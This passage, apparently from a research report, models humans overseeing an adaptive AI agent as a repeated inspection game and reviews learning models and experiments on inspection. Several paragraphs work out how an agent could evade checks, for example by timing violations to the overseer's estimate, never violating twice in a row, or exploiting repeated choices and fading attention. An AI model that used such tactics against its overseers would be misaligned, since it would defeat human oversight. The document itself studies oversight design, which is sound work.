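The second row applies when harm stays hidden unless someone checks, and the overseer checks a quarter of the rounds. The third row is based on the loss per round, which averages 2.5 for trusting this agent and is 1 for checking. Individual runs vary around these figures. A learner with a weight of 0.1 usually needs three violations to pass the threshold, which takes about six observations.

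Faster learning also makes the estimate less steady. If the agent violates at a constant rate of 20%, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.09 with a weight of 0.1 and about 0.17 with a weight of 0.3. The faster learner's estimate would often fall anywhere between 3% and 37%. Even if the agent's violation rate were a tolerable 5%, a single violation would raise the faster learner's estimate to at least 30%, and they would needlessly check at least the next two actions. A single violation usually wouldn't change what the slower learner does.

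A longer memory is only a weak defence against an agent that knows the rule. Suppose the agent violates whenever the overseer's estimate is below 20% and complies whenever it is above. If the overseer remembers only the last round, the agent gets away with a violation every other round, as in the example that ended the last section. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest round, it gets away with two in every seven rounds, and with a weight of 0.1, three in every thirteen. The overseer's average loss falls from 3 a round to about 2.1 and then 1.9, but that is still nearly twice what they would lose by checking everything. A sharp threshold makes the checks predictable however long the overseer's memory is, so the randomness in a logit rule would help.

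### A memory that adjusts to surprise

People might avoid the choice between speed and steadiness by forgetting faster when something has changed. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong describe a version of EWA that works this way, called self-tuning EWA. It replaces the fixed memory parameter with one recalculated each round from how surprising the opponent's recent play is. The surprise index is the sum of squared differences between how often the opponent has made each choice over the whole game and how often it has done so recently. The memory parameter is 1 minus half this index.

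In games with a stable pair of fixed choices, "recently" means the last round. If an opponent makes the same choice nine times and then a new one, the index is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and memory drops to 0.19. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, a player should expect some variation, so the recent window is as long as the number of choices in the mix. For the inspection game that is two rounds, and the formula simplifies to

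memory = 1 − (h − r)²

where h is the violation rate over the whole record and r is the rate over the last two rounds.

After 80 clean rounds, a first violation lowers memory only to about 0.76, but a second one immediately after it lowers memory to about 0.05, so the overseer almost starts again. If the violation rate has jumped to 50%, two violations in a row occur after six rounds on average. The overseer therefore adapts much faster than with a plain average, which needs 54 observations, but keeps a long memory while nothing changes. False alarms are still possible, because at a steady violation rate of 20%, two violations in a row occur after 30 rounds on average and lower memory to about 0.36.

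An adaptive agent could evade this detector by never violating twice in a row. Memory then stays at about 0.75 or above, even if the agent violates every other round.

The weight on forgone payoffs also varies in self-tuning EWA. In a game where players mix between two choices, it is half the current memory value, so it falls when the player is surprised. Camerer and colleagues compare this to freezing in the face of danger. Just when violations had started to come in pairs, an overseer who followed the rule exactly would give the least weight to the harm a caught violation could have done.

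In self-tuning EWA, only λ is estimated from data. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) finds that this model predicts behaviour in new games as well as full EWA does.

### Allowing for one's own influence

All of these learners make the Robinson Crusoe mistake of tracking the agent's behaviour without allowing for their own effect on it. Influence models include this effect. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others*, a person in such a model learns from the other player's choices and also anticipates how their own choices will change the other player's beliefs.

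A simple version for an overseer is

new x̂ = old x̂ + η × (V − old x̂) − κ × (C − ŷ)

where C is 1 if the overseer checked and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the checking rate that the overseer thinks the agent expects. The weight η measures ordinary tracking, and κ measures how much allowance the overseer makes for their own influence. Take an overseer with x̂ = 20%, ŷ = 25% and both weights at 0.1, who has just seen the agent comply. A fictitious player would lower the estimate to 18% whether or not they had checked. The influence player lowers it to 10.5% after a check, because the agent has just learned that checks are more common than it thought. After letting the action pass, they raise it slightly, to 20.5%, because the agent now has a little more reason to try something. Once they believe that the agent expects no checks at all, this upward push disappears.

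Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, fitted an influence model to an inspection game. Their 122 participants, 49 of whom had brain lesions, played 150 rounds as an employee who could work or shirk, against an algorithm that played the employer. The researchers compared models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The influence model averaged 306.3, against 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. For a single participant, a gap of about one point favours the influence model over reinforcement learning by odds of less than two to one.

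Participants who made more allowance for their own influence also earned more, with a correlation of 0.52. But the algorithm was designed to reward this, so the correlation does not show that the same skill would help against other opponents. The study also estimates κ only for the employee, not for the inspector, although an overseer has more use for this kind of reasoning because checks work mainly by deterrence.

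*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* describes a model of repeated rock-paper-scissors in which players work out how many steps ahead their opponent is reasoning and adapt to it. An influence player can also use strategic teaching, such as checking more than the current risk warrants so that the agent learns to comply.

### Fitting a model to choices

To fit a model, researchers run it through one person's record round by round and note the probability it gives to each choice the person made. For example, if the model predicts an 80% chance of a check in a round where the overseer checked, and a 40% chance in a round where they did not, it gave the second choice a probability of 60%. The likelihood of the two choices together is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameters that maximize this product over all rounds.

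A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better, so a more telling test is how well it predicts data not used to fit it. The two tests can rank models differently. In an early version of Camerer and Ho's study, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief models did but predicted the held-out data worse.

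The choice of held-out data matters too. Researchers can test whether a person's habits last by fitting a model to their first 100 rounds and predicting their last 50. Camerer and colleagues set a harder test by estimating parameters on 70% of the participants in each of seven types of game and predicting the choices of the other 30%. With one set of parameters, apart from λ, for all seven types, self-tuning EWA predicted 51% of choices correctly, compared with 49% for full EWA, 46% for reinforcement learning, 40% for weighted fictitious play and 36% for a static model with no learning.

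In the games with a mixed equilibrium, which are closest to the inspection game, the learning models had almost no advantage over the static model. Their success rates were between 33% and 36%, compared with 35% for the static model and 21% for random guessing. This may be because people close to a mixed equilibrium have little to learn. Even so, the learning models are a poor basis for predicting when a particular overseer will next check.

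Next-round predictions can also make a model look better than it is, because each one starts from what both players really did. A rule that only predicts that the overseer will repeat their last action might score well without showing how the session will develop. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, distinguish predicting the next round from simulating the whole course of play from its starting conditions. Predicting how a person would fare against a new agent requires the whole simulation, where a small error about the overseer changes what the agent does next. Ichimura and Bracht recommend estimating the parameters by next-round maximum likelihood, provided that the data cover enough different players.

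### When the data leave the parameters open

Ichimura and Bracht examined EWA in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If λ is zero, choices do not depend on attractions, so memory and the weight on forgone payoffs could have any value without changing the predictions. Play at the equilibrium of matching pennies, where both players choose at random, looks the same as play with λ at zero. Likewise, if an overseer checked 25% of actions at random, as the equilibrium of the worked game requires, those checks could not be used to estimate how the overseer learns.

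They also found a ridge in the likelihood, a line of parameter values along which the fit hardly changes because λδ stays the same. A person with λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5 may therefore be hard to distinguish from one with λ = 0.1 and δ = 1. As an overseer, the first responds more strongly to payoffs but discounts the violations they caught, so reminders of the harm a check prevented might help. The second already gives those violations full weight but chooses more erratically.

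Adding rounds gives researchers little more information about people's starting beliefs, such as how much an overseer trusts an agent on the first day, because the effect of those beliefs fades as play goes on. To estimate them better, researchers need more people.

Pooling data from many people creates its own problem, because people differ. Suppose half of a group usually checks, the other half usually doesn't, and both ignore the results. In the pooled data, people who checked before tend to check again. A model with one set of parameters for everybody can fit this pattern only with a low δ, which means that people learn mainly from the option they chose. Camerer and colleagues cite work by Nathaniel Wilcox showing that differences between people do lower the estimate of δ in games with a mixed equilibrium. Many of the estimates for such games are low. If accurate, they would mean that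 overseers learn little from the violations they catch, but they may be low partly because of pooling.

The estimates can also go wrong because the other player is learning. Suppose an overseer checks everything for 40 rounds, then checks nothing for 40 rounds because of other work, and never looks at the results. An adaptive agent soon complies in the first period and violates in the second. In the record, compliance tends to come just before a check and violations just before an unchecked round. A researcher who assumed that the overseer was reacting to the agent would conclude that violations made the overseer less likely to check. If the agent had behaved the same way throughout, the record would show no such pattern.

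Maximum likelihood works with two learners if the true rule is among the candidates and there is enough data. According to Camerer and colleagues, studies with simulated players found that fitting EWA usually identifies the simpler rule that generated the data. But those players did follow one of the rules being compared. We can't be sure that people do, and a person who is deliberately teaching the agent follows none of the simpler rules.

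Asking people what they expect reduces the need to guess their beliefs from their choices. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter had players report their beliefs about the opponent's next move and rewarded accurate reports. A model that used these stated beliefs predicted choices and round-to-round changes in choices far better than reinforcement learning or EWA did. In a study of oversight, researchers could ask participants before some decisions how likely they thought a violation was. Being asked might make people more careful, so researchers would need a comparison group that isn't asked.

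### Why a good fit may not carry over to a new opponent

A fitted parameter describes a person facing a particular opponent. Someone who played against a steady opponent might show a memory of 0.95 because they had no reason to forget anything. If self-tuning EWA is roughly right, the same person's memory would drop within a few rounds of facing an agent that changes, so 0.95 would badly overstate how slowly they react.

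People's beliefs about their opponent can matter as much as what the opponent does. In Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), *The Social Bayesian Brain*, participants beat artificial opponents that modelled their thinking when they believed they were playing one another, but lost to the same opponents when they believed they were playing a casino-style gambling game. An overseer might think of an AI agent as a colleague or as a faulty appliance, and parameters estimated from games between people may describe overseers with one attitude better than those with the other. Later experiments tested fitted models more directly by having people play against them.

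### Models found by automated search

The rules described so far all came from researchers' ideas about learning. Since 2025, several groups have had language models propose the rules instead. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues did this in 2025 to find short programs that describe human and animal behaviour. That same year, Milena Rmus and colleagues scored candidate programs by the BIC, which rewards simplicity as well as fit.

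In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to data from 411 people who played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against bots, making about 129,000 choices. The search began with a program that chose at random. A language model repeatedly rewrote the programs, and the search favoured those that predicted held-out choices well and were easy to read. The best program predicted people's choices significantly better than a version of EWA that kept separate attractions for every history of the last two rounds. It did about as well as a neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

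Many programs of very different complexity predicted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues examined the simplest of those close to the best. Its two main parts are a table and a model of the opponent. The table holds the value of each move given what both players did in the previous round, giving less weight to older rewards. The opponent model tracks how often the opponent has made each move overall. The program also tends to repeat its last choice. The two main parts resemble reinforcement learning and fictitious play, so the search supports the older idea of a hybrid even though it found a better predictor than EWA. Wang and colleagues present the program as a hypothesis about average behaviour, and it leaves out differences between people.

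An overseer who learned this way would notice that an agent violates 20% of the time, but their model of the agent would miss a simple pattern, such as violations that come only after an unchecked round. Only the table of values could pick up that pattern. The participants had an advantage over most overseers because the researchers told them that each bot's strategy was fixed. Even so, they won about as often as they would have by chance against the three most complex of the bots that followed simple fixed patterns.

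Wang and colleagues ran the same games with language models in place of the people. The three strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, reached a near-optimal win rate sooner than people did. The programs that best described these models tracked how the opponent's next move depended on earlier ones. The program found for people predicted the language models less well than the models' own programs did, and vice versa. The trained language model that played the human in the Oversight Game may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a person would learn to oversee.

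## Experiments and field data in which people inspect people

In laboratory inspection games, one person decides whether to check another, with real money at stake. The person under inspection learns from the inspector's behaviour, as an adaptive AI agent would, but at a human pace, and may also care about fairness.

### Inspecting the same employee for 70 rounds

In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), 17 pairs of people played as employer and employee. Partners and roles stayed the same for at least 70 rounds. Each player saw the other's choice after every round, so the employer learned about shirking even without an inspection.

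| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | employer 30, employee 20 | employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer does not inspect | employer 45, employee 20 | employer 5, employee 35 |

At equilibrium, the employer inspects in 75% of rounds and the employee shirks in 75%. In the experiment, employers inspected in 70% of rounds and employees shirked in 46%. Inspections became more common over about the first 45 rounds, then levelled off at the equilibrium rate for the last third of the session. Shirking hardly changed and stayed far below 75%.

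The employers inspected far too often to maximize their earnings in the current round. Inspecting earns more than not inspecting only if the employee shirks more than 75% of the time. At a shirking rate of 46%, inspecting earns about 21 points and not inspecting about 27. But the inspections left employees with only about one point to gain by shirking, and employers earned an average of 22.8 points a round instead of the 15 they would earn at equilibrium. An employer who committed to inspecting 76% of rounds, and whose employee always chose the better reply, would earn 33.6. The employers may have been deterring shirking on purpose, or they may have disliked failing to catch it. Some employees may have worked because they thought it was fair, and an AI agent might not share that motive.

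In other versions of the game, the employer could respond to the result by spending up to five points. Each point spent took three points from the employee or gave them three.

| What the employer could do after the round | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, but only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward, but only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Either, but only after an inspection | 66% | 31% |
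| Punish, with or without an inspection | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, with or without an inspection | 32% | 15% |
| Either, with or without an inspection | 20% | 11% |

Employees shirked less when employers could punish them, but actual punishment had little effect. When punishment required an inspection, employees caught shirking did so again in the next round 50% of the time if they went unpunished and 48% of the time after the heaviest punishment. Rewards had a larger effect. When employers could give them freely, employees who had worked without being inspected shirked in the next round 32% of the time if they got nothing and 2% of the time after the largest reward. Employers probably gave the most to employees who were already reliable, but rewards still predicted less shirking when Nosenzo and colleagues compared each employee's behavior only with that employee's behavior in other rounds.

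An overseer who blocks bad actions and ignores good ones uses only punishment. A developer could train an agent on approvals as well. But the employees may have worked to return a favour, and the agent might not respond the same way.

### When the penalty changes

In theory, a heavier penalty lowers the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested this with 196 people. Each group had two citizens, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, who each watched one citizen. The groups changed every round. A thief gained 5 points from each theft. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. Everyone played 15 rounds with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25, and about half started with the heavier penalty.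 The observed figures below give the middle half of the round-by-round rates.

| Penalty | Inspections at equilibrium | Inspections observed | Thefts at equilibrium | Thefts observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, played first | 83% | 48–56% | 50% | 54–66% |
| 6 points, played second | 83% | 54–64% | 50% | 64–72% |
| 25 points, played first | 20% | 42–56% | 50% | 44–52% |
| 25 points, played second | 20% | 31–40% | 50% | 33–46% |

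Inspectors inspected less under the heavier penalty, as predicted, but inspections fell by only roughly 10 to 17 percentage points instead of the predicted 63. Thefts fell by about 20 points, although they were predicted to stay the same.

Neither citizens nor inspectors earned as much as they could have, given how the other side behaved. With the light penalty, more than half of the citizens stole, so an inspector would have earned the most by always inspecting. When the heavy penalty followed the light one, inspectors checked about 35% of the time and a theft lost the thief nearly 4 points on average, but more than a third of citizens still stole.

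Inspection rates were closer to equilibrium in the second half of the session under both penalties, while theft rates were further from it. Similarly, employers' inspections reached the equilibrium rate, while employees' shirking stayed well away from it. The two halves involved different people for each penalty, so this may not be an effect of experience. Fifteen rounds may also be too few to see where play would settle. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, fitted fictitious play to the choices of what appear to be the same 196 people and concluded that people learn only slowly in inspection games.

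Inspectors also respond to their own payoffs more than equilibrium theory predicts. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors a stronger incentive to inspect in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose. An organisation that makes checking easier for its overseers might therefore get more checks as well as fewer violations.

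A penalty can also change the inspector's payoffs directly if the inspector receives the fine. Suppose the employee in the game above paid the employer a fine of 10 points whenever an inspection found shirking. Inspections would be worth more to the employer, so equilibrium shirking would fall from 75% to 50%. If the employer instead paid the employee a bonus of 10 points whenever an inspection found the employee working, inspections would cost more, and equilibrium shirking would rise to 83%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested fines and bonuses of this kind in games that each pair played only once, and found that fines deterred shirking.

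Some people check more when the penalty is heavier. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran a one-round experiment with 675 people in groups of three, where one person could take a donation meant for charity. An enforcer chose the probability of catching them, from 25% to 85%. Higher probabilities cost more, and the enforcer earned nothing from a catch. Enforcers set higher probabilities for heavier penalties when a participant had chosen the penalty, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. They may have seen a deliberately severe penalty as a sign that somebody took the offence seriously. However, few participants chose severe penalties, and the heaviest was chosen in only four groups.

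The potential takers did not anticipate this and, on average, expected about the same chance of detection whatever the penalty. An overseer who starts checking more often may do little to deter an agent until the agent can learn that the rate of checking has changed.

### How far play stays from equilibrium

Longer experiments with other games show whether more practice would close the gap. *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) analysed 12 games that, like the inspection game, give each player two choices and have only a mixed equilibrium. Each of the 864 participants played one game for 200 rounds, against an opponent drawn at random each round from a small group.

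Over all 200 rounds, average choice rates were about 4 percentage points from equilibrium in one role and about 13 points in the other. In the worst case, players made a choice 56% of the time when its equilibrium rate was 91%. In the role with the larger errors, average play was closer to fifty-fifty than equilibrium in every game.

There is no standard number of rounds after which people reach equilibrium. Employers reached their equilibrium inspection rate in about 45 rounds, employees were still far from their own equilibrium after 70, and many averages over 200 rounds of these games were also far from equilibrium. Even in the long experiments that Erev and Roth collected, equilibrium was not the best predictor of play.

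Chmura and colleagues came closest to the average choice rates by simulating players who use a rule called impulse matching. After each round, the player compares what each choice would have earned against the opponent's move, and the better choice receives an "impulse" equal to the difference. The player then makes each choice with a probability equal to its share of all impulses so far. Payoffs below what the player could have guaranteed count as losses, and the rule gives losses twice the weight of gains.

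In the worked inspection game, the overseer can guarantee a loss of no more than 1 by always checking. An unchecked violation loses 5, which is 4 more, so a violation gives checking an impulse of 4. When the agent complies, trusting it saves 1 point, but that is a gain and counts half, so the impulse toward trusting is only 0.5. If the agent learned by the same rule, play would settle with the overseer checking 54% of actions, compared with 25% at equilibrium, and the agent violating in 13% of rounds, compared with 20%. Violations would get through in about 6% of rounds instead of 15%, and the overseer would lose 0.83 a round instead of 1.

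The same calculation can be made for the laboratory inspection games, leaving out what citizens lose to each other's thefts.

| | Equilibrium | Impulse matching | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Employee shirks | 75% | 60% | 46% |
| Inspections, light penalty | 83% | 53% | 48–64% |
| Thefts, light penalty | 50% | 69% | 54–72% |
| Inspections, heavy penalty | 20% | 20% | 31–56% |
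| Thefts, heavy penalty | 50% | 33% | 33–52% |

Impulse matching correctly predicts that a heavier penalty will reduce theft, because a thief who is caught gets a larger impulse toward honesty. It predicts the behavior of the employers and employees less accurately. They stayed in the same pairs, which gave both sides a reason to think ahead, and the rule doesn't account for this. An overseer who works with one agent for months is more like these employers than like the inspectors who faced a new citizen each round.

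A different model, self-tuning EWA, which gives past experience less weight after a surprise, was best at predicting each person's next choice. It gave the best predictions for 47% of participants, and impulse matching did for 23%. Only these two models predicted better than using the average choice rate for each person's role. Yet when Chmura and colleagues simulated whole groups with self-tuning EWA, the simulated players made each choice close to 50% of the time in nearly every game, and the squared error was 18 times that of impulse matching. A developer may therefore need one model to predict the next check and another to predict the checking rate under a new policy.

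People also repeated their choice from the previous round 74% of the time, and did so more often as the game went on. If everyone had chosen at random each round, at the average rates for their role, the figure would have been about 60%. Some of the difference may be due to people having different favourite choices rather than to habit.

Either way, an agent could exploit the repetition. Suppose an overseer in the worked game checks 25% of actions overall but repeats their previous choice 74% of the time. The chance of a check right after an unchecked action is then about 17%. An agent that could see whether its last action had been checked could limit its violations to rounds that follow an unchecked action, and would gain about 0.23 a round, compared with nothing if the overseer checked 25% of actions at random.

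### Measuring cycles

Learning models predict that play in an inspection game can cycle around the equilibrium, and a steady average across pairs does not rule this out. Each of the 17 employers could have alternated between inspecting too much and too little, but at different times from the others, which would have kept the average steady.

A researcher can look for a cycle in one pair by tracking its moves around the loop that self-interest predicts: an unchecked violation, a caught violation, a needless check, unchecked compliance, then an unchecked violation again. A rotation index is the number of forward steps minus the number of backward steps, divided by the total. It equals 1 if every step goes forward. It averages zero if both players choose at random with fixed probabilities, because forward and backward steps are then equally common. For a group, the researcher can plot the share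 of people making each choice and count the turns around the centre in each direction.

Weak cycles take a long time to detect. If the true index is 0.2, it takes about 100 steps to distinguish it from zero by the usual two standard errors. At the equilibrium of the worked game, exactly one player changes choice in about 45% of rounds, so 100 steps take about 220 rounds. A single pair could therefore cycle weakly for 150 rounds without the cycle being detectable.

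Average choices can sometimes provide indirect evidence of a cycle. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option called Dumb. Each version has one mixed equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Learning theory predicts that play will approach the equilibrium in one version. In the other, unstable version, it predicts that players will move away from the equilibrium, stop choosing Dumb, and cycle through rock, paper and scissors. The TASP, or "time average of the Shapley polygon", is the average position on that cycle. People chose Dumb least often in the unstable version with high payoffs, as the theory suggests, but they did not stop choosing it altogether.

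In 2014 the same three economists published an experiment in which eight people played rock-paper-scissors in continuous time, each against the whole group at once. Players could see how much each choice was currently earning. The group's choices cycled clearly when players could change them only gradually, and faster and more erratically when players could change them instantly. In control sessions with separate, simultaneous rounds, the choices cycled little or not at all.

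Weak cycles do appear in separate rounds. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) explains them with a model in which a player's chance of changing move depends on whether they just won, tied or lost. A review, *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (2019), reports that the group rotated even though individual players showed no preference for changing in one direction, such as from rock to paper. This can happen if winners repeat their move more often than losers. When rock is common, people who chose paper tend to win and stay with it, while people who chose scissors tend to lose and switch, so paper becomes more common. The model doesn't explain how people come to have these response rates.

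In an extreme version of this pattern, the overseer and the agent in the inspection game each repeat a choice if it was the better reply to what the other just did, and switch if it was not. Their choices then repeat every four rounds. The overseer checks half the time, the agent violates half the time, and the overseer loses an average of 1.75 a round, compared with the 1 they would lose by always checking.

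Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 citizens and 1,000 inspectors who each chose the better reply to the average behaviour they had seen so far. Theft and inspection rates swung widely around the equilibrium, but the swings shrank quickly once the players' estimates or decisions included some random noise. The version of the simulation that best matched the real participants gave noise about half the weight in each decision. People whose decisions are this random would probably not produce large, regular cycles on their own.

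An AI agent might be less erratic than a person, and a developer might update it gradually on records from many overseers. That would be closer to the slow adjustment that produced clear cycles in continuous time. But the overseers would still make noisy decisions one action at a time, and the rock-paper-scissors results don't show which influence would be stronger.

### Restaurant inspections in Florida

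Professional inspectors return to the same places for years, much longer than any laboratory session lasts. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) examines Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. After adjusting for differences in what inspectors look for, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on their second visit.

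Jin and Lee attribute the gap to two causes. Restaurants learn what their inspector cares about and concentrate on complying with that, and inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit than on later ones. Jin and Lee consider the second cause the likely reason for the 13–18% that remained. They ruled out the possibility that inspectors had come to serve the restaurants' interests, and the possibility that the authorities had sent new inspectors to particular restaurants for a reason.

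Laboratory games leave out this decline in attention because their inspections always reveal the truth. A restaurant inspector can keep making every scheduled visit while finding less each time. Likewise, an overseer's log might show a steady checking rate even as the overseer reads each action less carefully, and an adaptive agent could learn which kinds of violation the overseer now misses.

The inspection reports record only the violations that inspectors found, so they can't fully separate the inspector's attention from the restaurant's behaviour. Suppose a returning inspector finds half of a restaurant's 20 violations and reports 10. A new inspector who reports 11.5 might be finding 57.5% of the same 20, or half of 23 because the restaurant has neglected things the previous inspector never looked for. Jin and Lee adjust for inspectors' differing criteria, but the split between the two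 causes depends on how well that adjustment works. The data also cover what inspectors find once they arrive, and provide little evidence about how they would decide whether to inspect. A study of AI oversight could measure attention more directly by planting known violations among the agent's actions and recording how many the overseer catches over time.

The distinction matters for rotation. Jin and Lee find in simulations that rotating inspectors and training them are both important. A new inspector brings fresh attention and also disrupts a restaurant's adjustment to the previous one. Rotating the overseers of an AI agent might restore attention in the same way. But if the agent learns from the records of all its overseers and can tell which one is on duty, it may already have adapted to the replacement.

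## How people react to recent outcomes, rare failures and missing feedback

People who oversee an AI agent bring habits they formed while making other choices. Psychologists study these habits by having one person choose repeatedly between options whose odds stay the same whatever the person chooses. The participant has no opponent, so these experiments show which mistakes people make without one, but not how people deal with one.

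### Rare harm and small samples

An overseer who checks an action accepts a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students six problems, one of which offered a similar choice. One option lost 3 points for certain. The other lost 32 points with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, so it was slightly worse on average. Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Over the six problems, the groups' choice rates differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people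 who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

Small samples were part of the reason. The median student drew only 15 outcomes per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13.

An overseer could make the same mistake with a complete record. Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, that each harmful action loses the overseer 100 points, and that each check loses them 1. An unchecked action loses 2 points on average, so the overseer should check everything. Suppose the overseer always finds out afterwards whether an action was harmful, but relies only on the last ten. There is a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance that all ten were harmless, in which case the overseer lets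 the next action pass. If one of the ten was harmful, the rate looks like 10%, so the overseer checks. This overseer checks only about 18% of actions and loses about 1.8 points per action, nearly as much as the 2 points they would lose by never checking.

According to Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, an event with probability p is missing from most samples of k outcomes when (1 − p)^k is greater than 0.5. This holds for samples of up to 13 outcomes when the event has a 5% probability, and up to 34 when it has a 2% probability.

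Psychologists disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people do so mostly because they have not met these events often enough. If so, showing overseers an accurate failure rate might solve the problem. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. An experiment that Erev describes supports them. Participants read that one option lost 1 for certain and that the other had a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, then chose between them 25 times. Before they had any feedback, they took the risk 49% of the time. They saw the outcomes of both options from the sixth trial on, and after five trials with feedback they took the risk 65% of the time. Both options lost 1 on average, so neither choice was a mistake, but the stated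 odds evidently had less influence once people had seen outcomes. An overseer might likewise follow a displayed failure rate for the first few actions and then rely on it less.

*Click or skip*, by Roth, Wänke and Erev, reports four laboratory experiments on the decision to check. It aims to explain why people skip terms and conditions that could save them money, yet check their phones while driving. It treats both as decisions from experience, meaning choices based on how earlier ones turned out. On this account, overseers would check too little when checks rarely find anything, even if the rare find matters a great deal, and too much when checks usually find something mildly useful.

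When people underweight rare losses, a change meant to help can also lead to more accidents. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, reanalysed a study in which 246 people made 100 choices in each of two or three tasks. In one task, a safe option always paid 0.6 points, a moderate risk usually paid 1.6 but lost 20 points 3% of the time, and a high risk usually paid 1.5 but lost 20 points 6% of the time. When the experimenters cut the 1.6 to 1.2, the safe option became the best on average, but accidents rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of choices because many people moved to the high risk, which now had the best usual payoff. Similarly, if skimming became slower, an overseer who can read an action carefully, skim it or approve it unread might start approving more actions unread.

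### How strongly the last outcome counts

People who give more weight to recent outcomes would underweight rare events even if their samples were large, because a rare event has usually not happened lately. Hertwig and colleagues tested for this recency effect by splitting each student's draws from each option into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the earlier half predicted 59% of final choices, and those in the later half predicted 75%.

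Erev and colleagues measured the effect of the latest outcome alone in 161 of their participants, who after each choice saw what every option had paid. Participants chose an option more often after trials in which it gave the best payoff than after other trials, by a median of 16 percentage points across options and tasks. Participants also repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time.

A difference of 16 points is smaller than standard learning models predict. Erev and colleagues fitted a model that keeps a weighted average of past payoffs, giving recent ones more weight, and it predicted a median difference of 41 points. A model in which people recall a few past trials at random predicted 16, matching the data. For 64% of the 246 participants, this model also predicted choices better than the weighted average did in a task not used to fit it. Mikhail Spektor and Dirk Wulff had earlier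 fitted the weighted average to the same data and concluded that about 32% of participants responded almost entirely to the latest outcome. Erev and colleagues agree that people differ widely, but find no separate group that responds this way.

It matters which model is closer to the truth, because an agent can exploit an overseer who relies on the latest actions much more easily than one who recalls past actions at random. In this example, the overseer checks whenever the ten actions they remember include a harmful one. If they remember the last ten, the agent can violate once every 11 rounds without any violation being checked. If they recall ten at random from the whole record, the same violation rate leads them to check about 61% of actions, at moments the agent can't predict. With the agent's payoffs from the worked inspection game, it would then lose about 1.5 points per violation on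 average. Random recall protects the overseer less well against rare violations. If the agent violates only 2% of the time, the overseer checks 18% of actions, and the agent still gains from violating.

In *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein analysed more than 200,000 choices and found that the first outcome people experienced had a substantial effect on their later behaviour. They argue that this explains much of people's tendency to underweight rare events. If 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, about 98% of overseers will see a harmless action first and form a good impression of the agent.

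People can also learn how much weight to give recent outcomes. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck gave participants a classification task in which each outcome was related to the ones before it, and found that participants adapted their reliance on recent outcomes to the structure of the task. The 16-point figure comes from choices with independent outcomes, so it may be too low for overseers of an agent whose violations come in runs.

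### A delayed reaction to rare events

The memory parameter in standard learning models makes the influence of an outcome fade steadily. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, analysed many learning experiments and found a wave-like pattern instead. After a risky option brought a rare success, people chose it relatively often on the next trial and least often on the trial after that. Their choice rate then rose for about 15 trials before falling again. Rare losses also produced a wave if people could see what both options had paid.

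Erev shows the pattern in data from 128 people who chose 100 times between a certain payoff of zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. The best reply to the rare outcome is to avoid the gamble if it was a loss and take it if it was a win. People were least likely to make the best reply three trials after the rare outcome and most likely to make it 11 to 16 trials after. If overseers react this way, they will check least often two or three actions after a harmful one gets through, and most often more than ten actions after.

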